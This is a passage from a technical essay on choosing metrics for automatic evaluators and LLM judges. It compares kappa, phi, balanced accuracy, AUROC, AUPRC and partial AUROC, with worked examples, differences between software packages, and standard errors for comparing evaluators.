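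Cohen's kappa adds information because it is closer to zero than phi unless the evaluator passes the same share of outputs as the human labellers do. The two have the same numerator, apart from a factor of 2. Evaluator 3 passes 50% of the outputs when only 30% are correct, and its kappa is 0.60 while its phi is 0.655. Rao and Callison-Burch therefore recommend reporting accuracy, kappa and at most one of the five equal coefficients.

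Their survey of 24 papers gives little sign that researchers make the mistake of reporting several of the five measures for yes/no verdicts. By their classification, 11 of the papers mainly use graded scores, seven compare pairs of outputs and only three use yes/no verdicts. A more common problem in the survey is that papers differ in how they handle ties and invalid answers, and rarely state their method.

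That choice can matter when a judge may also answer "cannot assess". Rao and Callison-Burch give an example with 100 items in which both the judge and the human labeller sometimes abstain. Dropping every item with an abstention gives an accuracy of 0.714, counting abstentions as fails gives 0.700, and treating them as a third category gives 0.600.

Another option with AUROC is to score the judge's abstentions halfway between fail and pass. For the 80 items with a definite human label, this gives an AUROC of 0.706, compared with 0.708 when abstentions are dropped and 0.690 when they are counted as fails. The middle score keeps all 80 items without counting any abstention as a pass or a fail.

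### The case for balanced accuracy

Collot and colleagues argue that balanced accuracy is the right measure for choosing a pass/fail judge to compare models. They want a measure that doesn't depend on prevalence, stays the same when the class labels are swapped, and gives both classes equal weight. AUROC also meets these conditions, but they prefer balanced accuracy because it needs only pass/fail verdicts. For such verdicts the two measures are equal, so they can differ only when a judge gives graded scores.

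They support the argument with a simulation of 100,000 scenarios. Each scenario has three judges with random true and false positive rates, and five models that violate a policy in 1% to 50% of their responses. A measure succeeds if the judge that scores highest on it, using 800 labelled examples, later ranks the five models most accurately. Balanced accuracy succeeded 75.2% of the time, ordinary accuracy 67.5% and the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, 61.7%.

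The simulation did not include phi, which may be a serious competitor. In another of their examples, 200 of 1,000 responses are violations.

| | TPR | FPR | Balanced accuracy | Phi |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge A | 0.25 | 0.025 | 0.61 | 0.35 |
| Judge B | 0.20 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.41 |

Collot and colleagues prefer Judge A because it preserves more of the true difference between two models. But the measured violation rates contain sampling noise, and Judge A's false alarms add to it. Suppose two models have true violation rates of 20% and 15%, and each judge sees 1,000 responses from each model. Judge A would measure rates of 7.0% and 5.9% on average, a difference of about 1.0 standard errors. Judge B would measure 4% and 3%, a difference of about 1.2 standard errors. Judge B is therefore slightly more likely to put the two models in the right order, consistent with its higher phi.

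Phi does better here because it measures a difference relative to its noise. Rho follows the p-values on ClassEval-RE for the same reason. But phi depends on prevalence, so this works only if violations are about as common in the labelled examples as in the responses to be compared. Balanced accuracy is safer when prevalence differs a lot between the two.

### Why straight lines are wrong for AUPRC

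An evaluator with many ties has few possible cut-offs, so its precision-recall curve has a few points with wide gaps between them. Evaluator 3 has two useful points. Accepting the five "high" outputs gives a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.6, and accepting everything keeps recall at 1 but lowers precision to 0.3. The area under the curve depends almost entirely on how the software fills the gap between recalls of 0 and 1.

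Average precision multiplies each rise in recall by the precision at the new point, which gives 1 × 0.6 = 0.60 for Evaluator 3. Some programs instead start the curve at a recall of 0 and a precision of 1, then draw a straight line to the first real point. The area under that line is 0.80.

At a recall of 0.5, the line gives a precision of 0.8, which is higher than a user can expect to get. A user who accepts only some of the "high" outputs has to pick them at random, and on average 60% of those picks will be correct, however many the user takes. The curve should therefore be flat at 0.6.

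Points on a ROC curve can be joined by straight lines, because choosing at random between two cut-offs gives true and false positive rates that lie on the line between them. Precision doesn't change linearly with recall, because its denominator, the number of accepted outputs, changes too. Davis and Goadrich (2006), in *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves*, recommend interpolating the numbers of accepted positives and negatives, then computing precision from them. In their example, one cut-off accepts 5 positives and 5 negatives, and the next accepts 10 positives and 30 negatives, so each additional positive brings five more negatives. The first additional positive lowers precision from 0.50 to 6/16, or 0.375, whereas a straight line would put it at 0.45.

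Straight-line interpolation can greatly overstate the area when positives are rare. Davis and Goadrich also describe a dataset with 433 positives and 56,164 negatives, and an evaluator whose only intermediate point has a recall of 0.02 and a precision of 1. Correct interpolation gives an area of 0.031, while straight lines give 0.50. Average precision would be slightly too low, at about 0.027, because it applies the precision at the end of each gap to the whole gap.

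Straight lines can also change which evaluator wins. The table adds a useless evaluator that gives all ten outputs the same score.

| | Average precision | Area with straight lines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluator 3 | 0.600 | 0.800 |
| Evaluator 4 | 0.639 | 0.514 |
| Same score for every output | 0.300 | 0.650 |

When straight lines connect the points on the precision-recall curve, the useless evaluator gets a higher AUPRC than Evaluator 4, even though Evaluator 4 orders 86% of the pairs correctly. Evaluator 4 gains nothing from the imaginary starting point because its top-scoring output is incorrect, so its real curve starts at a precision of 0.

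Breaking ties by position in the data file doesn't solve the problem, because Evaluator 3's average precision can then range from 0.478 to 1 depending on the order of the five "high" outputs. Breaking the ties at random gives 0.728 on average, which is higher than 0.60 because the precision at each correct output's rank includes that output itself. AUROC has no such discrepancy, since half credit for a tied pair is exactly the average over random tie-breaks.

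### What different software reports

In *Commonly used software tools produce conflicting and overly-optimistic AUPRC values*, Chen, Miao and colleagues (2024) compared ten programs. They estimate that more than 3,000 published studies have used them. Some programs join the points on the precision-recall curve with straight lines, some use steps as in average precision, and others use one of two versions of the interpolation that Davis and Goadrich recommend. Some also had bugs or questionable conventions. One program, PerfMeas, breaks ties by input order.

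The ten programs gave six different AUPRC values, from 0.416 to 0.684, for a yes/no classifier that picked out one type of immune cell among 836,148 blood cells. Joining the points on the precision-recall curve with steps generally gave the lowest values, and joining them with straight lines gave the highest. Most of the programs gave exactly the same AUROC.

The choice of program also changes the rankings in past competitions. Chen and colleagues used 14 combinations of program and method to recalculate the scores of 13 teams that tried to predict a complication of pregnancy. One team came first with three combinations, tenth with four and last with seven. Teams with a high AUPRC from PerfMeas tended to have a low one from another program, MLeval (the correlation was −0.76). In a contest to predict which genes certain proteins regulate, one of 29 classifiers came second with PerfMeas and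 25th with MLeval.

Chen and colleagues advise against straight-line interpolation. They also ask researchers to name the program, its version and its method, and to report results from more than one method where possible.

In scikit-learn, a widely used Python library for machine learning, the result depends on which functions the user calls. According to scikit-learn's *average_precision_score* page, the function average_precision_score switched from straight lines to steps in version 0.19. It still uses steps in version 1.9, which scikit-learn's *Version 1.9* (2026) release notes date to June 2026. A user can also compute the curve with precision_recall_curve and pass the points to the general-purpose function auc, which joins them with straight lines. For Evaluator 3, average_precision_score gives 0.60 and auc gives 0.80. An earlier edition of the scikit-learn page warns that the straight-line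 method "can be too optimistic".

Readers can't identify the method from the statistic's name either, because many papers use "AUPRC" for both methods. Lightning AI's *Average Precision*, the documentation for another popular Python library, gives the step-wise formula and describes the result as equivalent to AUPRC.

Li and colleagues evidently used steps to compute AUPRC for CodeRQ-Bench. They report 0.8044 for the plain LLM-as-Judge on ClassEval-RE. If that judge did give 138 of the 139 chains the same score, steps would produce this value, while straight lines would produce about 0.90. That is higher than the 0.887 they report for VERA, their best evaluator, even though the judge would have barely distinguished between any of the chains.

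## Is AUPRC the better metric when one class is rare?

Class imbalance alone is not a reason to prefer AUPRC to AUROC. AUPRC puts more weight on mistakes near the top of the ranking, whether or not one class is rare. It is the better choice when those mistakes do the most harm and the positive class is about as common in the test data as in the outputs the evaluator will score in use.

Recent papers disagree, and both sides give class imbalance as their reason. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues, 2026) uses AUROC to test detectors of false answers, citing its "robustness against class imbalance". *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* calls AUROC reliable for comparing models with different error rates. On the other side, Yu and colleagues consider AUROC alone insufficient because most of the answers in their data are correct.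 *VAE-Inf* (2026), on rare events such as card fraud, warns that AUROC can mislead under severe imbalance. *Plan First, Judge Later, Run Better* (2026), on faults in industrial equipment, calls AUPRC particularly informative for imbalanced data because precision ignores true negatives.

AUROC stays the same when positives become rarer, which one side of the debate calls robust and the other calls misleading.

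### Where the advice comes from

Much of the advice to use AUPRC goes back to Davis and Goadrich, who warned in 2006 that ROC curves can give "an overly optimistic view" when one class far outnumbers the other. If there are many negatives, a large rise in false positives barely changes the false positive rate. But precision compares false positives with true positives, so it falls sharply.

For example, suppose a dataset has 100 positives and 10,000 negatives, and an evaluator finds 80 of the positives without any false positives. If it then also labels 100 negatives as positive, the false positive rate rises from 0 to only 0.01, but precision falls from 1 to 0.44. Davis and Goadrich give a real example from cancer detection, where the ROC curves of two algorithms look similar and near ideal, but the precision-recall curves show a clear winner and a lot of room for improvement.

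The same paper proves that, on a given dataset, one evaluator's ROC curve is at least as high as another's everywhere if and only if the same is true of their precision-recall curves. The proof compares the evaluators at equal recall, where they have found the same number of positives, so the one with fewer false positives has both the lower false positive rate and the higher precision.

If one evaluator's curve is higher throughout, that evaluator therefore has both the higher AUROC and the higher AUPRC, however rare the positives are. The two areas can rank evaluators differently only when the curves cross, as they do for Evaluators 1 and 2.

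When curves do cross, the disagreement can be extreme. Davis and Goadrich give an example with 20 positives and 2,000 negatives.

| | AUROC | AUPRC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Curve I | 0.813 | 0.514 |
| Curve II | 0.875 | 0.038 |

Curve I belongs to a ranking that puts over half the positives at the top and ranks the rest poorly. The values for Curve II match a ranking that spreads the positives evenly among the top 500 negatives, with one positive for every 25 negatives. That ranking orders 87.5% of the pairs correctly, but at any useful cut-off only about 4% of the outputs it accepts are positive.

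Davis and Goadrich prefer precision-recall curves for highly skewed data, but they do not say that the area under that curve is a better way to choose between evaluators. The curve shows performance at every cut-off, so readers can look at the part that matters to them, whereas the area combines all the parts using fixed weights.

### The case for AUPRC

Saito and Rehmsmeier made the fullest case for precision-recall analysis of imbalanced data in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (2015). They start with a classifier that has a true positive rate of 0.6 and a false positive rate of 0.4 on two datasets of 20 items.

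| | Positives | Negatives | True positives | False positives | Accuracy | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Balanced | 10 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Imbalanced | 5 | 15 | 3 | 6 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

Both results fall at the same point on a ROC plot, but the classifier's positive verdicts are correct 60% of the time on the first dataset and 33% on the second.

Saito and Rehmsmeier simulated two classifiers with the same AUROC. One has good "early retrieval", which means that its top-ranked items are mostly positive. It spreads the positives' scores evenly between 0 and 1 and gives most negatives low scores. The other has poor early retrieval because it gives most positives high scores but spreads the negatives' scores evenly, so some negatives also rank near the top. They drew scores for 1,000 positives and either 1,000 or 10,000 negatives, and repeated this 1,000 times.

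The table gives the values that these score distributions imply for a very large sample.

| | Good early retrieval | Poor early retrieval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AUROC at any ratio | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| AUPRC, one positive per negative | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| AUPRC, one positive per ten negatives | 0.51 | 0.23 |

Of the two metrics, only AUPRC can distinguish the two classifiers. To find half of the 1,000 positives, the classifier with poor early retrieval accepts about 160 false positives in the balanced data and about 1,600 in the imbalanced data. Its precision falls from about 0.76 to 0.24, while its position on the ROC curve stays the same.

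However, AUPRC also differs between the two classifiers when the classes are balanced. The gap comes from where each classifier makes its mistakes, and imbalance widens it. Because the two score distributions are mirror images, swapping the classes and reversing the scores turns one classifier into the other. The one with poor early retrieval is therefore better at picking out negatives.

Saito and Rehmsmeier also tested how well five programs find genes of microRNAs, which are short RNA molecules that regulate other genes. Four were designed for this task. The fifth, RNAfold, predicts how RNA molecules fold and served as a baseline. The harder of the two test sets came from a worm genome and had 111 positives and 13,444 negatives, a prevalence of 0.8%.

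| Program | AUROC | AUPRC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RNAmicro | 0.886 | 0.054 |
| MiRFinder | 0.772 | 0.106 |
| ProMiR | 0.711 | 0.035 |
| miPred | 0.707 | 0.024 |
| RNAfold | 0.706 | 0.015 |

RNAmicro has by far the highest AUROC, but MiRFinder has twice its AUPRC. At one cut-off, MiRFinder's precision and recall are both about 0.25, so it flags roughly 28 real genes and 83 false alarms. A biologist who can check only about a hundred candidates in the lab would probably want MiRFinder. Someone who sees only the AUROCs would choose RNAmicro, and might also expect it to be right far more often than it is.

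Such cases are more common when positives are rare. At least half of the accepted outputs are positive only if the false positive rate is no higher than the true positive rate multiplied by p/q, the ratio of positives to negatives. With balanced classes, any evaluator that beats chance meets this condition. With one positive per 99 negatives, the false positive rate can't exceed about 1%. The other 99% of the ROC plot's width covers cut-offs at which most accepted outputs are wrong, and nearly all of AUROC comes from that part.

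This is the best argument for AUPRC with rare positives, but it depends on the user needing high precision. Someone who wants to catch nearly every faulty output and can tolerate many false alarms will use a cut-off in the part of the plot that matters little to a user who needs high precision.

### Does imbalance inflate AUROC?

In *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) argue that imbalance does not make AUROC too high. They simulated three classifiers on 10,000 items, with positive-to-negative ratios of 1:1, 1:9 and 1:99. Scores for negative items came from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Scores for positive items had the same standard deviation and a mean of 0.5 for the worst classifier, 1 for the middle one and 1.5 for the best. They repeated each simulation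 1,000 times.

Each classifier's median AUROC was the same at all three ratios, while AUPRC changed drastically. The values below again follow from the score distributions for a very large sample.

| | Worst | Middle | Best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AUROC at any ratio | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| AUPRC at 1:1 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| AUPRC at 1:9 | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.48 |
| AUPRC at 1:99 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.12 |

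Both statistics rank the three classifiers correctly at every ratio. As positives become rarer, the best classifier's AUPRC falls from 0.85 to 0.12, even though the classifier separates the classes equally well throughout. Its AUROC stays constant. Richardson and colleagues argue that rare positives lower AUPRC rather than inflate AUROC, which seems inflated only if one takes AUPRC as the true measure of quality.

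They also reply to the charge that a ROC curve hides poor precision: anyone who knows the ratio of positives to negatives can calculate precision from the curve. At one point on a ROC curve, for example, precision is 0.87 at a ratio of 1:9 and 0.39 at 1:99. Unlike the ROC curve, a precision-recall curve describes the classifier only on one particular mix of positives and negatives.

Their result depends on the new negatives having the same distribution of scores as the old ones. They illustrated this with a real task, predicting which parts of an antibody bind to its target. When they added negatives at random, AUROC stayed the same and AUPRC fell. When they added copies of the lowest-scoring negative, AUROC rose and AUPRC stayed the same.

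The example with ten outputs shows how large this effect can be. Suppose we add 70 blank answers, and both evaluators rank them all at the bottom. Each of the three correct outputs then ranks above 70 more incorrect ones, so AUROC rises from 15/21, or 0.714, to 225/231, or 0.974, for both evaluators. Average precision remains 0.778 for Evaluator 1 and 0.478 for Evaluator 2, because the blank answers all rank below the last correct output.

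Easy negatives may explain many reports of inflated AUROCs. Richardson and colleagues give the example of models that predict where a species lives. Researchers often extend the map to places where the species obviously can't survive, which makes the task easier as well as more imbalanced. AUROC correctly rises because the average pair is now easier to rank. The higher score misleads only readers who assume that the model can also rank the difficult pairs. An automatic evaluator's AUROC therefore depends on whether the incorrect outputs in the benchmark are plausible attempts or obvious failures.

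### Dividing AUPRC by prevalence

A random ranking has an AUPRC equal to prevalence, so dividing AUPRC by prevalence seems an obvious way to make datasets comparable. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* does this and interprets the ratio as the detector's advantage over random guessing.

Richardson and colleagues found that the correction doesn't work. Dividing the values for their three classifiers by prevalence gives:

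| Ratio | Worst | Middle | Best | Highest possible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1:1 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2 |
| 1:9 | 1.6 | 2.9 | 4.8 | 10 |
| 1:99 | 1.8 | 4.2 | 11.5 | 100 |

When AUPRC is divided by the prevalence p, the worst classifier at 1:99 scores higher than the best classifier at 1:1, partly because the maximum score is 1/p, which is only 2 for balanced classes. Rescaling AUPRC so that chance scores 0 and a perfect evaluator scores 1 has the opposite effect, lowering the best classifier's score from 0.71 at 1:1 to 0.11 at 1:99. Richardson and colleagues also tried subtracting prevalence, without success. No single adjustment can work for all evaluators, because the effect of prevalence depends on the shape of each evaluator's curve.

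On CodeRQ-Bench, VERA has a lower AUROC on SWEbench-RE than on ClassEval-RE (0.64 against 0.71), but a higher ratio of AUPRC to the share of correct reasoning (1.6 against 1.1). The difference in ratios mostly reflects the class balance, since the highest possible ratio is 5.3 on SWEbench-RE and 1.24 on ClassEval-RE.

The problem also affects comparisons between language models. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* reports that detectors of faulty tool calls work better on larger models than on smaller ones, by about 0.06 in AUROC and about 2 in normalised AUPRC. The maximum normalised AUPRC is 20 for a model that makes errors in 5% of its calls, but only 5 for a model that makes errors in 20%. The AUROC gain is therefore safer evidence that larger models' errors are easier to detect.

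### Partial AUROC

Richardson and colleagues accept that AUROC can miss differences at the top of the ranking. Their solution is the partial AUROC, the area under the ROC curve up to a chosen false positive rate. They use a limit of 0.1, so the area covers only cut-offs that classify at most 10% of the negatives as positive.

The raw area is small and hard to interpret, so they rescale it with a formula known as the McClish correction. If A is the area up to a false positive rate of f, then

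corrected partial AUROC = ½ × (1 + (A − f²/2) / (f − f²/2))

A random ranking has an area of f²/2 on average and gets 0.5. A perfect one has an area of f and gets 1.

With a limit of 2/7, the partial AUROC covers the first two incorrect outputs in the example. Evaluator 1 ranks two of the three correct outputs above the second incorrect one and scores 0.81, while Evaluator 2 ranks none above it and scores 0.42. With a limit of 0.1, Saito and Rehmsmeier's classifier with good early retrieval scores 0.71, and their classifier with poor early retrieval scores 0.57. Partial AUROC therefore shows the difference that they recommended precision-recall analysis to detect. Unlike AUPRC, it does not change with prevalence.

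In the antibody task, Richardson and colleagues compared an advanced model with a simple baseline.

| | Advanced model | Simple baseline | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AUROC | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.02 |
| AUPRC | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.09 |
| Partial AUROC | not given | not given | 0.07 |

The small difference in AUROC stays the same when the data are resampled to a 1:1 ratio, so class imbalance does not cause it. The advanced model's advantage is concentrated at the top of the ranking, which AUPRC and partial AUROC both weight more heavily.

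Choosing the limit for partial AUROC is difficult. Richardson and colleagues imagine a laboratory that can test 100 antibodies out of 100,000 and suggest that it could use their limit of 0.1. But if nearly all of the antibodies are negatives, that limit includes cut-offs with up to 10,000 false positives, 100 times as many antibodies as the laboratory can test. A limit of about 0.001 would fit the budget better. The formula for partial AUROC does not include prevalence or costs, but choosing a sensible limit requires knowing both.

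### Which mistakes each statistic rewards

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, compare the two statistics by asking how much each one improves when an evaluator corrects a mistake. Their first theorem writes both in terms of the false positive rate at the scores of the positive items:

AUROC = 1 − average of FPR

AUPRC = 1 − q × average of (FPR / share of items accepted)

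Both averages are taken over the positives, with the cut-off set at each one's score in turn. Evaluator 2 ranks two of the seven incorrect outputs above all three correct ones, so FPR is 2/7 at each of these cut-offs and AUROC is 1 − 2/7, or 0.714. The correct outputs rank 3rd, 4th and 5th out of ten, so the shares of outputs accepted are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. Dividing 2/7 by each share gives 0.95, 0.71 and 0.57, which average 0.746. AUPRC is then 1 − 0.7 × 0.746, or 0.478, the same as before.

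The factor q is the same for every evaluator on a dataset. AUPRC differs from AUROC in ranking evaluators because it divides by the share of outputs accepted, which makes a false positive count for more when the evaluator has accepted few.

The second theorem is about correcting a single mistake, which means swapping a negative with the positive immediately below it in the ranking. McDermott and colleagues prove that every correction raises AUROC by the same amount, and they state that a correction higher in the ranking always raises AUPRC by more than one lower down.

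Suppose the correct outputs rank 2nd, 5th and 7th out of ten. AUROC is then 0.619 and average precision is 0.443. Three corrections are possible.

| Correction | Gain in AUROC | Gain in average precision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First correct output, from place 2 to 1 | 0.048 | 0.167 |
| Second correct output, from place 5 to 4 | 0.048 | 0.033 |
| Third correct output, from place 7 to 6 | 0.048 | 0.024 |

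The top correction raises average precision seven times as much as the bottom one. In general, moving the k-th of m correct outputs from place n to place n − 1 adds k/(m × n × (n − 1)). This formula does not include the number of incorrect outputs further down the list, so class imbalance is not the reason average precision gives more weight to the top.

The formula also shows that the second theorem has exceptions. If the only two correct outputs are in places 6 and 8, moving the first up one place adds 0.0167 to average precision, and moving the second up one place adds 0.0179. The lower correction can add more when precision rises quickly further down the list. The gain usually falls with n because n × (n − 1) grows faster than k, so the theorem describes the general tendency well.

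### When groups have different prevalence

AUPRC's preference for the top of the ranking can also favour one group of items over another. In their third theorem, McDermott and colleagues consider a dataset with two groups, in one of which positives are very rare. They assume that the evaluator is perfectly calibrated for that group, so that, for example, 30% of its items with a score of 0.3 are positive. As positives in that group become rarer, the probability that the correction that raises AUPRC most involves only items from the other group approaches 1.

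This happens because a calibrated evaluator gives low scores to nearly everything in a group with few positives. The other group then fills the top of the ranking, where corrections raise AUPRC most. For example, if half of the solutions to easy programming problems are correct but only 1% of the solutions to hard ones are, choosing the evaluator with the highest AUPRC would tend to favour improvements on the easy problems.

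McDermott and colleagues tested this with simulated scores for two groups, with prevalences of 5% and 1% and a starting AUROC of about 0.85. They optimised the scores for either AUROC or AUPRC. In one experiment, they made 50 corrections in a row, each time choosing the one that most improved the metric. In another, they repeatedly drew 15 random reshufflings of the scores and kept the best. Optimising AUROC improved both groups together, but optimising AUPRC improved the group with more positives much more, and in the second experiment it made the other group worse.

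These simulations are small. Each group had 200 items in the first experiment and 100 in the second, so the group with fewer positives had only about two in the first and one in the second. Averaging over 20 datasets reduces the noise, but the experiments are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

The results on real data are weaker. McDermott and colleagues trained models on four datasets about income, repeat offending, law students and hospital patients, and divided each by sex and by race. They then measured how strongly a model's overall AUROC or AUPRC correlated with an advantage for the group with more positives. The results were mixed where prevalence differed little between the groups, but where it differed more, AUPRC favoured the group with more positives more strongly than AUROC did. Across the eight combinations of dataset and attribute, Spearman's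 rho between the size of this effect and the difference in prevalence was 0.905 (p = 0.002).

The effect was mild overall. McDermott and colleagues attribute this partly to prevalence ratios far below the fivefold ratio in their simulations. For automatic evaluators, a simple precaution is to report results separately for each type of task.

### How the claim spread

McDermott and colleagues also searched more than 1.5 million papers, with help from a language model, for the claim that AUPRC is better than AUROC under class imbalance. They found it in 424 papers, of which 167 gave no citation and 135 cited only papers that do not make the claim. The other 122 (29%) cited at least one paper that does.

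144 papers cited Davis and Goadrich, the most common mistaken source, for the claim that AUPRC is the better metric when one class is rare. Davis and Goadrich made that claim only about the curves, not the areas under them. *Plan First, Judge Later, Run Better* is a recent paper that makes the claim about areas without a citation at that point. *VAE-Inf* cites Saito and Rehmsmeier, who support it more directly because they compare areas as well as curves.

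Because the advice is poorly sourced, the number of papers repeating it is weak evidence for it, though it could still be true.

### Costs matter more than imbalance

Authors who recommend AUPRC for rare classes are often concerned about one kind of error, but they don't agree on which. *Gravitational Lenses in UNIONS and Euclid (GLUE) I* (2025), a search for galaxies that bend the light of objects behind them, emphasizes precision because false positives are a serious problem. *BiPETE* (2025), which predicts alcohol and substance use disorders from health records, describes AUPRC as well suited to rare conditions where missed cases have serious consequences.

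The choice of measure depends on which kind of error is more serious. If it is false positives, users will set a high cut-off, and mistakes at the top of the ranking matter most. McDermott and colleagues recommend AUPRC for such cases, for example when choosing a few molecules for expensive drug tests, as long as fairness between groups is not a concern. Users who are more worried about missed cases will set a low cut-off, so the important positives are those near the bottom of the ranking, to which AUPRC gives the least weight.

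When missing a positive is especially harmful, McDermott and colleagues recommend AUROC. It suits this case better than AUPRC, but neither gives extra weight to low-scoring positives. The false positive rate at a fixed high recall is a more direct measure, and *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* reports it at 90% recall. This measure favours Evaluator 2, which has the same AUROC as Evaluator 1 but finds all three correct outputs sooner.

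AUPRC isn't always the better metric, even when false positives are harmful. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects both AUROC and AUPRC for users who must keep the share of false positives among accepted items below a limit, and instead measures recall subject to that limit. Evaluator 1 has the higher average precision, but Evaluator 2 is the better choice if at least 60% of accepted outputs must be correct, because it can find all three correct outputs and Evaluator 1 only two. If the requirement is 90%, Evaluator 1 is better, because it finds two and Evaluator 2 finds none.

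Recent guidance for medicine treats class imbalance and the consequences of errors as separate issues. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, reviewed 32 measures and concluded that there are "no grounds to call AUROC misleading". They argue that AUROC measures how well a model separates people with and without a condition, and that the consequences of errors should be measured separately. They object that AUPRC mixes the two by ignoring true negatives, without any explicit weighting of how serious each error is.

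They make a similar objection to partial AUROC, because the cut-off implied by a minimum acceptable true or false positive rate depends on prevalence and on the other rate. They also warn that no AUROC is high enough to show that a model is useful. The published version of the guidance, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), lists AUROC among the essential measures, together with a calibration plot, a plot of predicted probabilities for each class, and a measure of clinical utility that takes costs into account.

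The objection about true negatives is stronger in medicine than in some other fields. Correctly sparing a healthy patient an operation is a real benefit, while leaving one more irrelevant page out of search results adds little. Van Calster and colleagues accept that true negatives may be largely irrelevant outside medicine. They do matter for an automatic evaluator that screens answers before users see them, because it has to reject wrong ones. When an evaluator instead picks a few good examples from a large pool, the number of bad examples at the bottom hardly matters.

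### Matching the test data to the use

AUPRC predicts an evaluator's precision in practice only if positives are about as common there as in the test data. In the search for gravitational lenses, for example, the training sample has one lens for every 46 other galaxies, but the sky has roughly one for every 10,000. A classifier with a precision of 0.90 at the first ratio would have a precision of only about 0.04 at the second, if its true and false positive rates stayed the same. An AUPRC from the sample would therefore be far too optimistic, which is the usual criticism of AUROC.

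Imbalance in a benchmark sometimes results only from how researchers collected the data. AUPRC depends on the mix of correct and incorrect outputs, so a value calculated on such a benchmark may not apply to the mix that users see. If the prevalence in use is known, one can recalculate the precision-recall curve for it from the ROC curve. AUROC is easier to interpret when that prevalence is unknown or varies.

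These conditions help explain why both choices in the 2026 papers can be reasonable. Datta and colleagues tested whether detectors of false answers get worse in languages for which models have less training data. On questions about capitals, the largest model they tested, a 70-billion-parameter LLaMA, answered 86% correctly in English and about 31% in Urdu. One detector's AUROC fell from 0.80 in English to about 0.71 in Urdu. With false answers as the positive class, the chance level of AUPRC would have risen from 0.14 to about 0.69, so AUPRC could have risen even though the detector was worse in Urdu.

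Yu and colleagues mainly compared different methods on the same answers from the same model, so prevalence was the same for all methods in each comparison. AUPR-E, their AUPRC for errors, is a sensible addition to AUROC for someone who can recheck only the most suspicious answers, whether errors are rare or make up half of the answers.

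## Small samples and wrong labels

A benchmark with a few dozen outputs in its smaller class can show that an evaluator beats guessing, but often can't show which of two evaluators is better. Random labelling errors pull AUROC towards 0.5, and labels that share a bias with an evaluator's scores can make a useless evaluator score higher than a good one.

### The standard error of AUROC

VERA's AUROC of 0.64 on SWEbench-RE comes from 21 correct and 90 incorrect chains of reasoning. Another sample of the same size would give a somewhat different value. The 1,890 pairs make the dataset look more informative than it is, because each correct chain appears in 90 of them. If one correct chain is unusually hard to recognise, many of its 90 pairs will be discordant.

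Hanley and McNeil give a standard error that allows for this overlap. For m correct and n incorrect outputs and an AUROC of A, it is the square root of

[A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (m × n)

Q₁ is the chance that two random correct outputs both outscore one random incorrect output. Q₂ is the chance that one random correct output outscores two random incorrect ones. A reader who knows only A can use the approximations Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A), which are exact if the scores follow exponential distributions. Hanley and McNeil found that other common distributions give nearly the same standard error.

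For VERA, Q₁ is 0.471, Q₂ is 0.500 and A² is 0.410. The numerator is 0.23 + 20 × 0.061 + 89 × 0.090, or about 9.45. Dividing by 1,890 gives 0.0050, and the square root of that, 0.071, is the standard error. The 95% interval for AUROC extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 0.50 to 0.78. For Somers' D, whose scale is twice as long, the interval runs from 0.00 to 0.56.

The smaller class largely determines the precision. The table keeps AUROC at 0.64 and changes the number of outputs.

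| Correct | Incorrect | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 21 | 90 | 0.071 |
| 21 | 900 | 0.066 |
| 42 | 90 | 0.053 |
| 55 | 56 | 0.052 |

Adding 810 incorrect outputs reduces the standard error much less than adding 21 correct ones. Even with unlimited incorrect outputs, the standard error would not fall below 0.065.

These figures are approximate. Swapping the classes and reversing the scores leaves AUROC unchanged, but the formula then gives 0.063 instead of 0.071 because it is based on exponential distributions, which are not symmetric. The interval is also unreliable when AUROC is close to 1, because the estimates are then skewed towards 0.5.

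A high AUROC and balanced classes both reduce the standard error. In Hanley and McNeil's example, a radiologist rated 109 brain scans, 51 of them abnormal, with an AUROC of 0.893. The standard error was 0.032, less than half of VERA's, with almost the same number of cases.

### Comparing two evaluators

ReCEval's AUROC on SWEbench-RE is 0.544, also with a standard error of 0.071, so VERA leads by 0.096. If the two evaluators had scored different chains, the standard error of the difference would be √(0.071² + 0.071²), or 0.100. But they scored the same chains, and a chain that is hard for one evaluator may also be hard for the other. *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983) takes this correlation into account:

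SE of the difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × r × SE₁ × SE₂)

where r is the correlation between the two AUROC estimates. If r is 0.5, the standard error falls to 0.071 and the lead is 1.35 standard errors. It would reach the usual threshold of 1.96 only if r were about 0.76 or higher. A table of AUROCs does not reveal r, so readers of the published results cannot tell whether VERA's lead over ReCEval on this dataset is more than chance. Li and colleagues averaged three runs, which reduces randomness in the evaluators' scores but not the luck of which 21 correct chains are in the dataset.

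VERA's lead over SocREval on CoderEval-RE is more secure. It is 0.12, with a standard error of 0.058 even if one ignores the pairing.

Anyone who has the individual scores can use the DeLong test, which estimates the correlation from the data:

1. For each correct output, find the share of incorrect outputs that score lower. For each incorrect output, find the share of correct outputs that score higher. Ties count half.
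2. Do this for both evaluators and subtract one evaluator's share from the other's, output by output.
3. Divide the variance of these differences among the correct outputs by m, and the variance among the incorrect outputs by n. The sum is the squared standard error of the difference in AUROC.

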